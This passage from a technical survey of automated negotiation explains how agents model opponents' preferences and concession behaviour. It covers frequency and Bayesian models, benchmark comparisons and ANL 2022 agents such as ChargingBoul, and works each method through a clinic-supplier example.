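The value scores are less reliable. The supplier has offered €24,000 four times, €22,000 once and €20,000 never, so these prices score 1.00, 0.25 and 0.00, against true scores of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00. For the warranty, one year scores 1.00 and three years 0.67, which is the right order. But the model reverses the order for delivery. The supplier prefers six weeks but has proposed one week in three of its five offers, because it concedes most easily on delivery.

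Even so, the estimate is good enough for the choice the clinic faced earlier between two deals, each worth 0.50 to it. The estimated utilities of these deals for the supplier are 0.89 and 0.51, and the true ones are 0.60 and 0.40, so the clinic would correctly pick the deal the supplier prefers. Over all twelve deals, the correlation between estimated and true utilities is 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

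With so few offers, the result depends heavily on their order. The last two offers are worth the same to the supplier, so it could just as well have sent them in the opposite order. The final weights would then have been 0.38 for price, 0.32 for delivery and 0.30 for warranty, wrongly ranking delivery above warranty.

Other versions of the model avoid this problem by counting how often one particular value appears. Agent Smith bases an issue's weight on the share of offers that contain its most frequent value. In the example, this gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The N.A.S.H. agent's model assumes that the opponent's first offer is its favourite, and counts how often the opponent returns to each value in that offer. This gives 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33, the closest of the three models to the true weights. The assumption holds for many agents but not for IAMcrazyHaggler, a competition agent that picks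 its first offer at random.

### When the opponent repeats itself

An opponent that repeats its offer causes a different problem. Because no issue has changed, the HardHeaded model raises every weight by the same amount and rescales, which pulls the weights towards equality. With three issues and an increment of 0.1, each repeat divides a weight's distance from 1/3 by 1.3, so ten repeats remove 93 per cent of the estimated differences between the weights. Tunalı and colleagues observed this effect in their experiments. It matters because many strong agents repeat offers for long periods to avoid giving away information. The Boulware supplier repeats its opening demand for more than half the session.

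They fixed the model by comparing blocks of offers instead of single offers. For each issue, a chi-squared test checks whether the mix of values has changed from one block to the next. If the opponent seems to have conceded on at least one issue, the model raises the weights of the issues whose mix stayed the same. If nothing has changed, it leaves the weights as they are. The increment also shrinks with time, because opponents may start to concede on important issues near the end. It is 97 per cent of its full size halfway through the session and 41 per cent with a tenth of the time left.

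The repaired model also dampens the value counts by adding one to each and taking the fourth root. If one value has appeared 80 times and a second value only four times, the second scores 0.50 instead of 0.05, so a long run of repeats no longer makes every other value look nearly worthless.

To test the repair, Tunalı and colleagues ran 3,200 negotiations in eight scenarios against five opponents. Their agent always used HardHeaded's bidding strategy, with either the old model or the new one. They measured accuracy in four ways:

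- the correlation between estimated and true utilities over all possible deals;
- the difference in area under the estimated and true Pareto frontiers;
- the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the issues;
- the error in the value scores, with more weight on the values the opponent likes.

On the first measure, the old model's average ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 across the scenarios and the new model's from 0.83 to 0.91. The ranking of issues improved most. In a travel scenario, the rank correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73. The old model did slightly better only in a small scenario about buying a laptop, with an overall correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. The experiment measured accuracy, not how much the new model improves an agent's negotiation results. Some later agents use the new model, including the learning agent in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral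 Negotiation* (2022).

### Testing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

Unlike a frequency model, the Bayesian model that Hindriks and Tykhonov published in 2008 estimates how much utility the opponent was asking for when it made each offer. The agent keeps a list of possible utility functions for the opponent, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every offer.

Each hypothesis has two parts. The first is a ranking of the issues by importance. With n issues, the model turns a ranking into weights by the formula

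wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

where rᵢ is n for the most important issue and 1 for the least important. Three issues therefore get weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The exact numbers may be wrong, but Hindriks and Tykhonov cite earlier work by Faratin and colleagues to argue that the right ranking is usually enough for good trade-offs.

The second part is a shape for each issue's value scores. The scores may rise steadily from the lowest value to the highest, fall steadily, or peak in between. For example, a seller's scores usually rise with price, while a buyer's scores for quantity may peak at an intermediate amount. These shapes can also approximate more complicated preferences, because the agent averages over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

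To judge a hypothesis, the agent needs to know roughly how much utility the opponent was trying to get when it made an offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that it starts with its best deal and then concedes at a steady rate. In their experiments, the predicted utility in round t is

u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

A hypothesis h fits an offer b well if the utility that h assigns to b is close to this prediction. The likelihood follows a bell curve:

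P(b | h) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(u(b | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

The parameter σ measures how uncertain the agent is about the opponent's rate of concession. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's old probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the clinic knows that the supplier wants a high price, late delivery and a short warranty, and considers two rankings of these issues equally likely. The true ranking is price, warranty, delivery, and the false one is delivery, warranty, price. The opening offer of €24,000, six weeks and one year has a utility of 1.00 under both, so the clinic learns nothing about the weights from it. In round 1 the supplier offers €24,000, one week and one year, which has a utility of 0.83 under the true ranking and 0.50 under the false one. The predicted utility is 0.95. The probability of the true ranking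 rises from 0.50 to 0.99 with σ = 0.15, but only to 0.74 with σ = 0.30.

The full model becomes too large to compute as issues are added. With n issues and m possible shapes for each, it has n! × mⁿ hypotheses. That is 162 for three issues with three shapes each, but about 35 trillion for ten issues with five shapes each. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore developed a scalable version that learns each weight and each shape separately. To update its belief about the weight of price, for example, the agent keeps its current estimates for the other issues, adds what price would contribute under each possible weight, and compares each total with the predicted utility. With ten issues, and five possible weights and five possible shapes for each, it has only 100 hypotheses to update. The agent must calculate all the updates from the old estimates, because otherwise the issues it updates first would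 bias the rest.

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the full Bayesian model in a scenario with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, in which the two sides had opposite preferences on every issue. Different agents played a dealer against the same buyer. The dealer with the Bayesian model scored 0.83 and the buyer 0.76. When the dealer conceded without considering the buyer's preferences, it scored 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. A dealer using the Trade-off strategy, which uses public knowledge about the issues to select offers similar to the opponent's, scored 0.78 and the buyer 0.77. In a scenario with ten issues and about seven million deals, agents with the scalable version of the model performed much like the Trade-off agent but reached a somewhat better agreement. All these tests used one opponent strategy, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

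### When the assumed rate of concession is wrong

The Bayesian model can be badly wrong if the opponent does not concede at the assumed rate. Suppose the supplier makes its small concession on delivery in round 1 and then repeats the offer. The predicted utility keeps falling, and once it is below 0.67, it is closer to the 0.50 of the false ranking than to the 0.83 of the true one, so every further repeat counts as evidence for the false ranking. With σ = 0.15, the probability of the true ranking falls from almost 1 to 0.04 by round 13, although the supplier has revealed nothing new since round 1. Setting σ to 0.30 helps, but the final probability is still only 0.31.

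Hindriks and Tykhonov acknowledge that opponents may not behave this way, but argue that some concession is usually necessary to reach an agreement. They also suggest a safeguard for erratic opponents. If the probabilities stay roughly equal after many offers, the agent can conclude that it is learning nothing, concede little and wait for an acceptable offer. This would not help the clinic in the example, whose model gives one ranking a high probability at every stage except while it switches to the other. It would be better to estimate the opponent's concession style as well and use that estimate for the predicted utility.

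### Estimating the reservation value

Some of the earliest opponent models estimated the opponent's limit, or reservation point. According to Hindriks and Tykhonov, Zeng and Sycara used Bayes' rule in the 1990s to learn this limit in negotiations over a single issue. For each of several possible limits, the agent estimates how likely an opponent with that limit would be to make the offer it has just received.

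For example, a clinic negotiating only over price may think the supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be €20,000 or €22,000, which averages €21,000. It knows that suppliers tend to open about 10 per cent above their limit. When the supplier opens at €24,000, the clinic judges the probability of that offer to be 0.4 if the limit is €22,000 and 0.1 if it is €20,000. The probability of the higher limit therefore rises to 0.8, and the clinic's estimate rises to €21,600. The estimate changes only because the clinic knows how suppliers usually open.

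When a negotiation covers several issues, the agent first needs a preference model to estimate how much utility each offer gives the opponent. It can then fit a concession curve to these utilities and extrapolate it to the deadline. In the 2024 ANL, agents could skip the first step because they received their opponent's utility function, though not its reservation value. RVFitter, a sample agent in the league's software, fits both the shape of the curve and its end point.

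However, early offers contain very little information about the end point. The Boulware supplier has e = 0.2 and concedes to 0.20. A supplier with e = 0.23 that concedes only to 0.50 would have targets within 0.002 of these for the first half of the session. The agent can only distinguish the two limits late in the session, when it has little time left to use the answer. Even then, the method finds only the lowest utility the opponent plans to ask for, which may be well above the lowest it would accept. A Hardliner's offers, for example, contain no information about its reservation value.

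Vente and colleagues also mention estimating the opponent's deadline when it is private. An agent that knows the deadline can judge whether stalling is likely to work.

### What a preference model is worth

An accurate opponent model is useful only if it leads to better deals. In the most informative early comparison, *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012), Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues took preference models from competition agents and put them all into the same simple strategy. The strategy had a time-dependent target and, among the offers close to it, sent the one the model rated best for the opponent. It came in four versions, from Boulware (e = 0.1) to Conceder (e = 2).

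These agents negotiated against eight opponents in seven scenarios with between 27 and 188,160 possible deals. The researchers also tested the strategy with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's utility function. One set of sessions had a deadline of three minutes of real time. The other limited only the number of rounds, so a slow model was not a disadvantage. The 17,920 sessions took nearly two months on a single computer.

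| Model | Type | Average utility, three minutes | Average utility, rounds | Rounds per three-minute session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | – | 0.7285 | 0.7235 | 7,220 |
| HardHeaded | Frequency | 0.7260 | 0.7196 | 7,218 |
| Agent X | Frequency | 0.7257 | 0.7191 | 7,231 |
| N.A.S.H. | Frequency | 0.7257 | 0.7192 | 7,198 |
| IAMhaggler | Bayesian | 0.7178 | 0.7111 | 7,004 |
| Agent Smith | Frequency | 0.7156 | 0.7199 | 4,745 |
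| No model | – | 0.7125 | 0.7050 | 7,352 |
| Scalable Bayesian | Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 | 4,836 |

HardHeaded's model was the best in the three-minute sessions and raised average utility by 0.0135. Perfect knowledge of what the opponent wants raised it by 0.0160, so its simple counting captured 84 per cent of the possible gain. Agreements also came slightly earlier, after 48.7 per cent of the session instead of 50.2, and their average distance from the Pareto frontier fell from 0.0059 to 0.0017.

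A gain of 0.0135 is small, less than 2 per cent of the average utility. One reason is that the models made almost no difference in the three scenarios, out of seven, that had fewer than 400 possible deals. In the largest scenario, travel, the best four models raised utility by 0.039 on average, and perfect knowledge raised it by 0.041. Models also helped more in scenarios where the typical deal was far from the Pareto frontier, since an agent choosing without a model was more likely to waste value. Both patterns are plausible, but they come from only seven scenarios, and the largest also had one of the highest average distances from the frontier, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of distance.

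The gain depended even more on the opponent. HardHeaded's model gained 0.0515 against Gahboninho, a tough competition agent, and 0.0388 against IAMcrazyHaggler. An opponent that concedes little will accept few of the agent's possible offers, and an agent without a model can easily miss them. Against HardHeaded itself, the same model gained nothing, and even perfect knowledge gained only 0.0015. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that HardHeaded's own model already steers both sides towards efficient deals, which leaves little for a second model to improve.

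These figures cover only one use of a preference model, choosing the opponent's favourite among similar offers. The strategy's target utility depended only on time, so the agent never used the model to hold out for more. The experiment does not measure how much an agent could gain by using a model to find the least it must concede. It also does not compare these agents with MiCRO, which uses no opponent model.

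### Why counting did better than Bayes

The Bayesian models start from a more detailed theory of the opponent, yet three of the four frequency models beat both of them in the three-minute sessions. Baarslag and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that updating a model takes time, so the agent makes fewer offers. The agent averaged 4,836 rounds with the scalable Bayesian model and 7,352 without a model, and it earned less with the model. Agent Smith's model was about as slow, but it rose from sixth place to second, behind only perfect knowledge, when time didn't matter.

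Computing time is therefore an objection to slow models, but not to preference models in general. The agent using HardHeaded's model completed only 2 per cent fewer rounds than the agent without a model. Without time pressure, the four frequency models still improved on having no model by 0.0141 to 0.0149, compared with 0.0074 for the scalable Bayesian model.

The second explanation, that frequency models assume less about the opponent's strategy, probably accounts for the remaining difference. For example, IAMcrazyHaggler makes random offers above a fixed utility. A Bayesian model that assumes steady concessions will be increasingly wrong about these offers as the session goes on. A frequency model estimates that the opponent likes all its offers about equally, which is close to the truth. Against this opponent, both Bayesian models did worse than no model. The scalable one also lost 0.0535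 against an opponent that went through every possible deal in order of its own utility, although this is a kind of steady concession.

The IAMhaggler version saves time by ignoring repeated offers. Baarslag and colleagues think this explains its disappointing results without time pressure, because a slow conceder's repeats can be informative. The clinic example showed that counting repeats can also lead to wrong conclusions. With either approach, a wrong concession curve makes it harder to infer what a stubborn opponent wants when its offers don't change.

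The comparison does not show that Bayesian inference is worse in principle. Baarslag and colleagues left out the original 2008 model because it could not handle scenarios with more than about 1,000 deals. They instead tested two faster approximations, each with a fixed assumption about concession. A Bayesian model that described the opponent's behaviour more accurately might do better, but it would need more computing time.

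Frequency models are also less suited to continuous issues, which this experiment did not test. They count how often an opponent repeats a value, so they work best when an issue has a short list of options. If the issue is a price in cents, the opponent may never name the same figure twice. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) points out that the model would then need a scenario-specific measure of how similar two values are. The rising, falling and peaked shapes of the Bayesian model extend naturally to continuous issues.

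### Learning from a few offers

The models in the experiments had thousands of offers to learn from, but in many settings an agent gets far fewer. Hindriks and Tykhonov put the usual number of moves before an agreement at about 5 to 30, and an agent can learn little from a single offer. In a negotiation over ten issues with five values each, an agent has dozens of scores and weights to estimate, and it cannot estimate them all precisely from so few offers.

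An agent may not need a precise estimate of its opponent's preferences, since many offers only help refine a number that would not change the agent's choice. In the hand calculation, the clinic had the right ranking of issues after three offers. After five, it could choose correctly between two deals even though it had the supplier's delivery preference backwards. Restricting the possible preferences in advance, as the Bayesian model does with its rankings and simple shapes, also reduces how much the agent has to learn, but the model may miss a preference outside the permitted set. For example, both types of model normally assume an additive utility function, so neither can represent dependence between issues.

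An agent that has negotiated with similar opponents before can also prepare a model in advance and correct it as new offers arrive. Hindriks and Tykhonov proposed building an average preference profile for each type of negotiation from data on many negotiators. Such a starting point should help most in short sessions, but it can mislead the agent if the new opponent is unusual.

When the parties can talk, their messages are further evidence of what they want. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends the Bayesian model of 2008 by using a language model to extract information about preferences from the opponent's messages. A supplier that mentions a shortage of delivery vans may reveal in one sentence what would otherwise take many offers to infer. The numerical part of the method still judges each offer by its distance from an assumed concession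 curve, so the estimates can be wrong if the supplier concedes more slowly than the curve predicts.

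## The case for recognising how the opponent behaves and adapting to it

Even if the ultrasound clinic knew the supplier's utility function exactly, it could not tell how much to demand, because suppliers with identical preferences can concede at different times and by different amounts. The table shows four such suppliers and the best result the clinic can get from each.

| Supplier | Best result for the clinic | Available after |
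|---|---|---|
| Conceder (e = 5), down to a target of 0.20 | 0.90 | 35 per cent of the session |
| Boulware (e = 0.2), down to 0.20 | 0.90 | 96 per cent |
| Boulware (e = 0.2), down to 0.50 | 0.65 | 93 per cent |
| Hardliner | 0.30 (no deal) | – |

If the clinic holds out for 0.90, it does as well as it can against the Conceder and the more flexible Boulware. Against the Boulware that stops at 0.50, it ends up with its reservation value of 0.30 when it could have had 0.65. All four suppliers have the same preferences, so even a perfect preference model could not distinguish them, and the clinic also needs a behaviour model.

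### Using one session to prepare for the next

In the example with deals A and C, the Boulware and the Hardliner looked the same until the last move, when it was too late for a test. Repeated meetings remove this obstacle. Suppose the agent meets the same opponent 50 times and insists on A in the first session. If the opponent is the Boulware, the agent gets 0.9 every time, or 45 in total. If it is the Hardliner, the agent gets nothing in the first session and offers C in the other 49, for a total of 14.7. An agent that always offers C gets 15. Compared with that, the test loses 0.3 if it fails and gains 30 if it succeeds, so it is worth making whenever the probability of a Boulware is above 1/100, rather than the 1/3 required in a single session.

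The 2022 ANL let agents learn about particular opponents and adapt to them across sessions. According to Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, each agent met every other agent 50 times in 60-second sessions, knew its opponent's name and could save files between sessions. The 2013 contest also allowed storage, but it kept opponents anonymous, so an agent could not prepare for a particular one.

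The 2022 organisers generated a new scenario for each session, so an agent could not reuse an offer that had worked before or its estimate of the opponent's preferences. It had to record information that would still apply in a different scenario, such as how late in the session the opponent started to concede.

### Measuring when an opponent starts to move

ChargingBoul, an agent that Joe Shymanski entered in 2022 and described in the December 2025 paper *ChargingBoul*, records two numbers about each opponent at the end of a session. One of them, the unique bid index, estimates when the opponent began to make new offers. ChargingBoul splits the list of offers it received in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the later half has more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats this on that half. Otherwise it stops.

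Suppose an opponent makes 16 offers, of which the first 12 repeat one bid and the last four are all new.

| Offers examined | Different offers in earlier half | Different offers in later half | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 9–16 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 2 | 2 (stop) |

Each step halves the part of the session that remains, so an index of k corresponds to the time 1 − 0.5ᵏ. An index of 2 corresponds to 75 per cent of the session, exactly when the new offers began. An index of 5 corresponds to 96.9 per cent and an index of 7 to 99.2 per cent.

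New offers are not necessarily better, so ChargingBoul also computes an average utility index. This index works in the same way but compares the offers' average utility for ChargingBoul. Suppose eight successive offers are worth 0, 0, 0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.65. The last four average 0.45 and the first four 0.10, so the index rises to 1. Within the last four, the final two average 0.575 and the other two 0.325, so it rises to 2. The final offer is better than the one before it, so the index ends at 3.

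ChargingBoul classifies an opponent with a unique bid index of 5 or more as a Boulware. If that index is below 5, it classifies the opponent as a Hardliner when the average utility index is 2 or less, and as a Conceder when the average utility index is above 2.

### Conceding as late as the opponent

In its first session with an opponent, ChargingBoul uses a default strategy. Its target utility at time t is

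g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

This is the time-dependent curve used earlier for the Boulware supplier, with a top of 1 and a bottom of m. The defaults are m = 0.5 and E = 0.1, which put the target at 0.83 when a tenth of the session is left. ChargingBoul then picks a random deal from a band around the target, and the band widens over time. The randomness lets it explore more deals and makes its pattern harder to detect. If the deal it picks is worth less than the best offer it has received, it proposes that offer instead.

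If the opponent was a Boulware in the previous session, ChargingBoul resets E for the next one:

E = 0.2 × 2^(5 − index)

Each extra point on the index halves E and delays ChargingBoul's concessions. The aim is to concede about as late as the opponent, so that neither side profits from the other's impatience. When the session enters its last phase, at

t > 1 − 0.5^index

without an agreement, ChargingBoul makes a much larger concession.

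| | Index 5 | Index 7 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Target after 90 per cent of the session | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Target after 95 per cent | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Start of the last phase | 96.9 per cent | 99.2 per cent |
| Length of the last phase in a 60-second session | 1.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Under the two formulas, an opponent that follows a curve with the estimated E still has about 15 per cent of its total concession to make when the last phase begins, whether the index is 5 or 7. ChargingBoul therefore waits until the opponent has nearly reached its limit before making its own large move.

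That move lowers m from 0.5 to 0.3, which immediately cuts the target from 0.57 to 0.40. ChargingBoul also proposes back the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to ChargingBoul and its frequency model estimates that the offer is worth less than 0.6 to the opponent. The second condition is meant to deny a good deal to opponents that have kept too much for themselves. For example, an offer worth 0.35 to ChargingBoul and 0.90 to the opponent would fail it. This protection does not last long, because with an index of 5 the ordinary target falls below 0.35 after 98.5 per cent of the session, and from then on ChargingBoul is likely to propose the same offer anyway.

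Against a Conceder, ChargingBoul sets m to 0.4 to make a deal more likely, even though such an opponent gives way easily. This lower limit matters only near the deadline, by which time a real Conceder should already have offered something better. Shymanski lists stronger responses to Conceders and Hardliners among the possible improvements.

### Why ChargingBoul refuses to yield to Hardliners

ChargingBoul does not concede late in the session to an opponent it classifies as a Hardliner. Its target stays at 0.5 or above until the deadline, so it usually lets the session fail rather than take a deal worth 0.3. Shymanski argues that Hardliners succeed only by exploiting agents that concede, so a failed session hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul.

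In a league of 19 agents, each agent's score is an average over 18 opponents. Suppose a Hardliner always demands a deal worth 0.9 to itself and 0.3 to ChargingBoul, and a failed session is worth 0 to both, as in 2022. If ChargingBoul always refuses, it lowers the Hardliner's average by 0.050 and its own by 0.017. It gains on the Hardliner but loses ground to every other agent that accepts the 0.3. A loss of 0.017 is large in a league where only about 0.001 separated ChargingBoul from the winner.

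Refusal can still make sense if the Hardliner is a close rival in the ranking, or if it learns. An opponent that learns has a reason to concede more if it gets nothing from ChargingBoul in session after session, but not if it gets 0.9. If the opponent's rules are fixed and its ranking doesn't matter, ChargingBoul gains nothing by refusing and loses 0.3 in every session.

### Other ways to remember an opponent

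AgentFO2, another adaptive agent in the 2022 league, measured the Hamming distance between offers, which is the number of issues on which two offers differ. In the ultrasound scenario, an opponent that chooses each offer at random changes 1.67 of the three issues on average, while one that repeats the same offer changes none. Renting explains that AgentFO2 used these distances to sort opponents into time-dependent conceders, random agents and others. It then set its minimum target utility based on the opponent's type and its records of earlier sessions.

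SuperAgent divided each session into time slots rather than assigning the opponent a label. For each slot, it saved the average value of the opponent's offers to SuperAgent and their estimated average value to the opponent. In the next session, it demanded at least the first average in the corresponding slot. Near the end, it made offers above the second average to give the opponent a reason to accept. It made these more generous offers at random, because an opponent that could count on them would wait for them. According to *Super Agent* (Zimmer, Nageris and Hefer, 2022), its designers wanted it to win both of the league's prizes, one for its own average utility and one for the combined utility of both sides.

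A schedule of utility thresholds transfers poorly between scenarios that differ greatly in difficulty. Renting found that agents averaged a utility of 0.81 in the scenarios where the two sides' preferences were most compatible and 0.47 where they conflicted most. After an easy session, SuperAgent's thresholds may be impossible to meet in a harder one.

DreamTeam109Agent avoided part of this problem by recording a quota for each opponent. The quota was the percentage of possible deals, counting down from the best, that the agent would accept. With a quota of 5 per cent, it would accept any of the top 50 deals out of 1,000, whatever their utility. It raised the quota if past sessions had ended with low utility, because a poor result might come from refusing decent offers and then having to accept a bad one at the deadline. The agent also measured how fast the opponent replied, estimated how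 many rounds were left, and accepted the current offer if the round was probably the last.

Tjaronchery10Agent ran the kind of test described for deals A and C. It behaved as a Hardliner in its first few sessions with each opponent to see which ones would yield. After three unsuccessful sessions it became slightly more flexible, and it could repeat this adjustment several times.

Suppose a normal strategy earns 0.6 per session and a Hardliner earns 0.9 from an opponent that yields. Over 50 sessions, finding such an opponent adds 15, while three failed sessions lose 1.8, so the test is worthwhile if at least 11 per cent of opponents yield. But if the agent needs five adjustments of three sessions each before it reaches a deal, it loses 9 against an opponent that resists, and about 38 per cent of opponents would have to yield. Tjaronchery10Agent's small adjustments may have contributed to its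 finish near the bottom of the league, although the ranking alone is not enough to separate their effect from that of the rest of its design.

### Predicting the rest of a session

An agent that meets an opponent only once has to learn while it negotiates. It can extrapolate from the offers received so far, as RVFitter does to estimate a reservation value. The 2010 competition agent described in *IAMhaggler* used a curve of the form U₀ + eᵃtᵇ, where U₀ is the utility of the opponent's first offer, and recalculated a and b after every new offer. This method works if the opponent's concessions roughly follow that formula, but it provides no estimate of how far the prediction could be wrong.

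The same team's next agent, described by Williams, Robu and colleagues in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, used Gaussian-process regression. This statistical method fits a smooth curve without assuming a fixed formula and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The agent scores each offer by its own utility, which it can calculate exactly, so it needs no model of the opponent's preferences. It divides a six-minute session into 10-second windows and keeps only the best offer from each, which filters out noise and reduces thousands of offers to at most 36 data points. For every future time t, the regression then gives a mean μₜ and a standard deviation σₜ for the best offer the opponent is likely to make.

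The agent first looks for t*, the time at which the opponent's offers should be worth most after discounting. Suppose it expects the offers to rise steadily in value from 0.30 at the start to 0.70 at the deadline. Without a discount, it should wait until the end. If discounting multiplies a deal's value by e⁻ᵗ, where t is the fraction of the session elapsed, then (0.30 + 0.40t)e⁻ᵗ is highest a quarter of the way through. The deal is then worth 0.31, compared with 0.26 at the deadline.

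Next, the agent decides what utility to ask for at that time. It assumes that the opponent will accept any deal that is no better for the agent than what the opponent would itself offer by then. The best demand u* therefore maximises

uʳ × P(U ≥ u)

where U is the predicted offer at t*. The parameter r represents the agent's attitude to risk, and r = 1 simply maximises expected utility. If the prediction has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best demand is 0.48, which the opponent should accept with a probability of 0.88. With r = 3, the agent asks for 0.56 and expects acceptance with a probability of only 0.66.

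The agent moves its target towards u* gradually, since the prediction may be wrong. It draws a straight line from its current target to u* at time t*, and follows that line until the next prediction. For example, if its target is 0.95 after a quarter of the session, and it plans to ask for 0.48 after 85 per cent, the target falls by about 0.02 in the next 10 seconds. Each new prediction changes the line, so the whole path is usually curved.

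Williams and colleagues tested the agent against the six best entrants of 2010 in three scenarios, each with and without a discount. With r = 1, it had the highest average utility, 0.492, ahead of 0.430 for Agent K, the 2010 winner. Most of the advantage came from the largest scenario, where the other agents each scored at most 62 per cent as much as it did. In the smaller scenarios, some agents beat it by up to 16 per cent.

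With r = 4, the agent's average fell to 0.459, but most of its opponents lost even more. Against a copy of itself, its average fell from 0.722 to 0.605. A risk-seeking setting may therefore help an agent win a tournament while giving its user worse deals. Williams, Robu and colleagues report in *IAMhaggler2011* that they chose r = 3 for the 2011 competition, where the agent came third.

Later designers made the calculation less demanding. Dragon, presented by Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues in *Automated Negotiation Based on Sparse Pseudo-Input Gaussian Processes*, replaces the full data with a smaller set of artificial points. It outperformed leading agents from 2011 and 2012 in various scenarios. Agent K used a much simpler prediction. It estimated the best offer it could expect, E_max, from the average and variance of past offers, and set its target to 1 − (1 − E_max)tᵅ, where α controls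 how fast it concedes. If E_max is 0.6, the target ends at 0.6, whatever the value of α.

### Recognising a known strategy

An agent that only predicts a curve ignores everything else that could identify its opponent. If many opponents use strategies from a known set, the agent could try to recognise which one it faces. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, trained a neural network to distinguish ten strategies. Eight came from finalists in the 2014 to 2017 competitions, and the other two were a simple Boulware strategy and making random offers.

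The researchers had an agent with a mild form of tit-for-tat negotiate against each strategy, in sessions of up to 100 rounds. They converted every offer into actual or estimated utilities for both sides, so that the network could compare different scenarios. They also classified each move by how it changed both sides' utilities. For example, when the supplier switches from delivery in six weeks to delivery in one, it loses 0.10 and the clinic gains 0.40, so the move is a "concession". A move that makes both sides worse off is "unfortunate". The network processed the moves one at a time and output a probability for each of the ten strategies.

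The table gives its accuracy when the opponent's preferences came from a known set but the agent did not know which ones the opponent had. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Scenario | Possible deals | 20 rounds | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | 18 | 26.9% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 81.4% |
| Car | 240 | 35.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% | 93.1% |
| Tram | 972 | 39.7% | 71.3% | 73.0% | 98.7% |
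| University | 11,250 | 53.8% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 94.2% |
| Average | | 39.0% | 61.7% | 66.6% | 91.9% |

Accuracy rises by 25 percentage points in the last 20 rounds, when it is almost too late to use the result. Li and colleagues think this is because most of the finalists bargain hard and reveal their differences only in their last few offers. They suggest using the result in the next session with the same opponent.

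But the next session may involve a different scenario. When the researchers trained the network in one scenario and tested it in another, its accuracy ranged from 22 to 58 per cent after 60 rounds and from 40 to 72 per cent after 100. This test is closer to the conditions of the 2022 league, where the scenario always changed. When the scenario stayed the same but the opponent had preferences that the network had not seen in training, accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from 34 to 89 per cent.

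An agent does not always need high accuracy. With deals A and C, it should act on a verdict of "Boulware" if that verdict is right more than a third of the time. But correctly naming the strategy is useless unless the agent knows a good response to it. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, not whether it led to better deals. Their network must also choose one of the ten strategies, so it will be wrong whenever the opponent uses a different one.

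### When the types overlap

Strategies are harder to tell apart in scenarios with few possible deals. With 18 possible deals, at least 82 of an agent's 100 offers must repeat earlier ones, so even a steady conceder can resemble a Hardliner for long periods. This explains the network's low accuracy in the bank robbery scenario and also affects simpler classifiers.

The Boulware supplier with e = 0.2 shows how ChargingBoul's rule can fail. With only twelve possible deals, the supplier's offers stop becoming more varied before the session ends. The last eighth of the session contains six different offers, four in each half, with two appearing in both. The unique bid index therefore stops at 3, which is too low for a Boulware. The average utility index reaches at least 3, so ChargingBoul would classify the supplier as a Conceder, even though it repeated its opening demand for more than half the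 session. With many more possible deals, the same concession curve could produce a much higher unique bid index.

None of ChargingBoul's three categories fits an agent that makes random offers, either. In each comparison, the later half of such an agent's offers is equally likely to have a higher or lower average utility than the earlier half, so the average utility index exceeds 2 only one time in eight. ChargingBoul would therefore usually treat a Random Walker as a Hardliner and make no late concessions to it.

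Short sessions cause another error. Sixteen offers allow at most four halvings, so an opponent that makes only 16 can never count as a Boulware, however late it concedes. In Renting's data, sessions with GEAAgent, another 2022 entrant, averaged 31 offers. An early agreement also distorts the index, because ChargingBoul divides the list of offers rather than the time available. If a session ends in a deal after 80 per cent of the time, an index of 5 means that the opponent moved at about 78 per cent. ChargingBoul would place that movement at 96.9 per cent and concede too late in the next session.

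### When the opponent adapts as well

A record of past behaviour is useful only if the opponent behaves in a similar way again. ChargingBoul relies on its indices from the previous session, so an opponent that has changed since then will mislead it. ChargingBoul's own adaptation may even cause the change. If two agents use its formula and each overestimates the other's index by 1, both might start with E = 0.1, which corresponds to an index of 6. Each then uses 0.05 in the next session, 0.025 in the one after and 0.0125 in the third. By then, because each has tried to match the other, both still have a target of 0.90 when only 2 per cent of the session is left, which puts agreement at much greater risk.

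The 2022 agents did not all diverge in this way. When Renting extended the league to 1,000 sessions per pair of agents, average utilities changed most in the first 400 sessions and then became fairly stable. However, AgentFO2's results got markedly worse as the tournament went on, so more experience of an opponent does not guarantee a better response to it.

Adapting to stubborn opponents can also reward them, as in the earlier example with ten sessions. In the Gaussian-process method, a predicted offer of 0.60 led to a demand of 0.48. If the opponent concedes less and the prediction falls to 0.30, with the same margin of error, the agent lowers its demand to 0.23. DreamTeam109Agent's quota has a similar effect, because the agent demands less from opponents that have given it poor results. ChargingBoul instead refuses to yield to Hardliners. These two agents finished almost level at the top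 of the 2022 league, so their results do not show which response is better.

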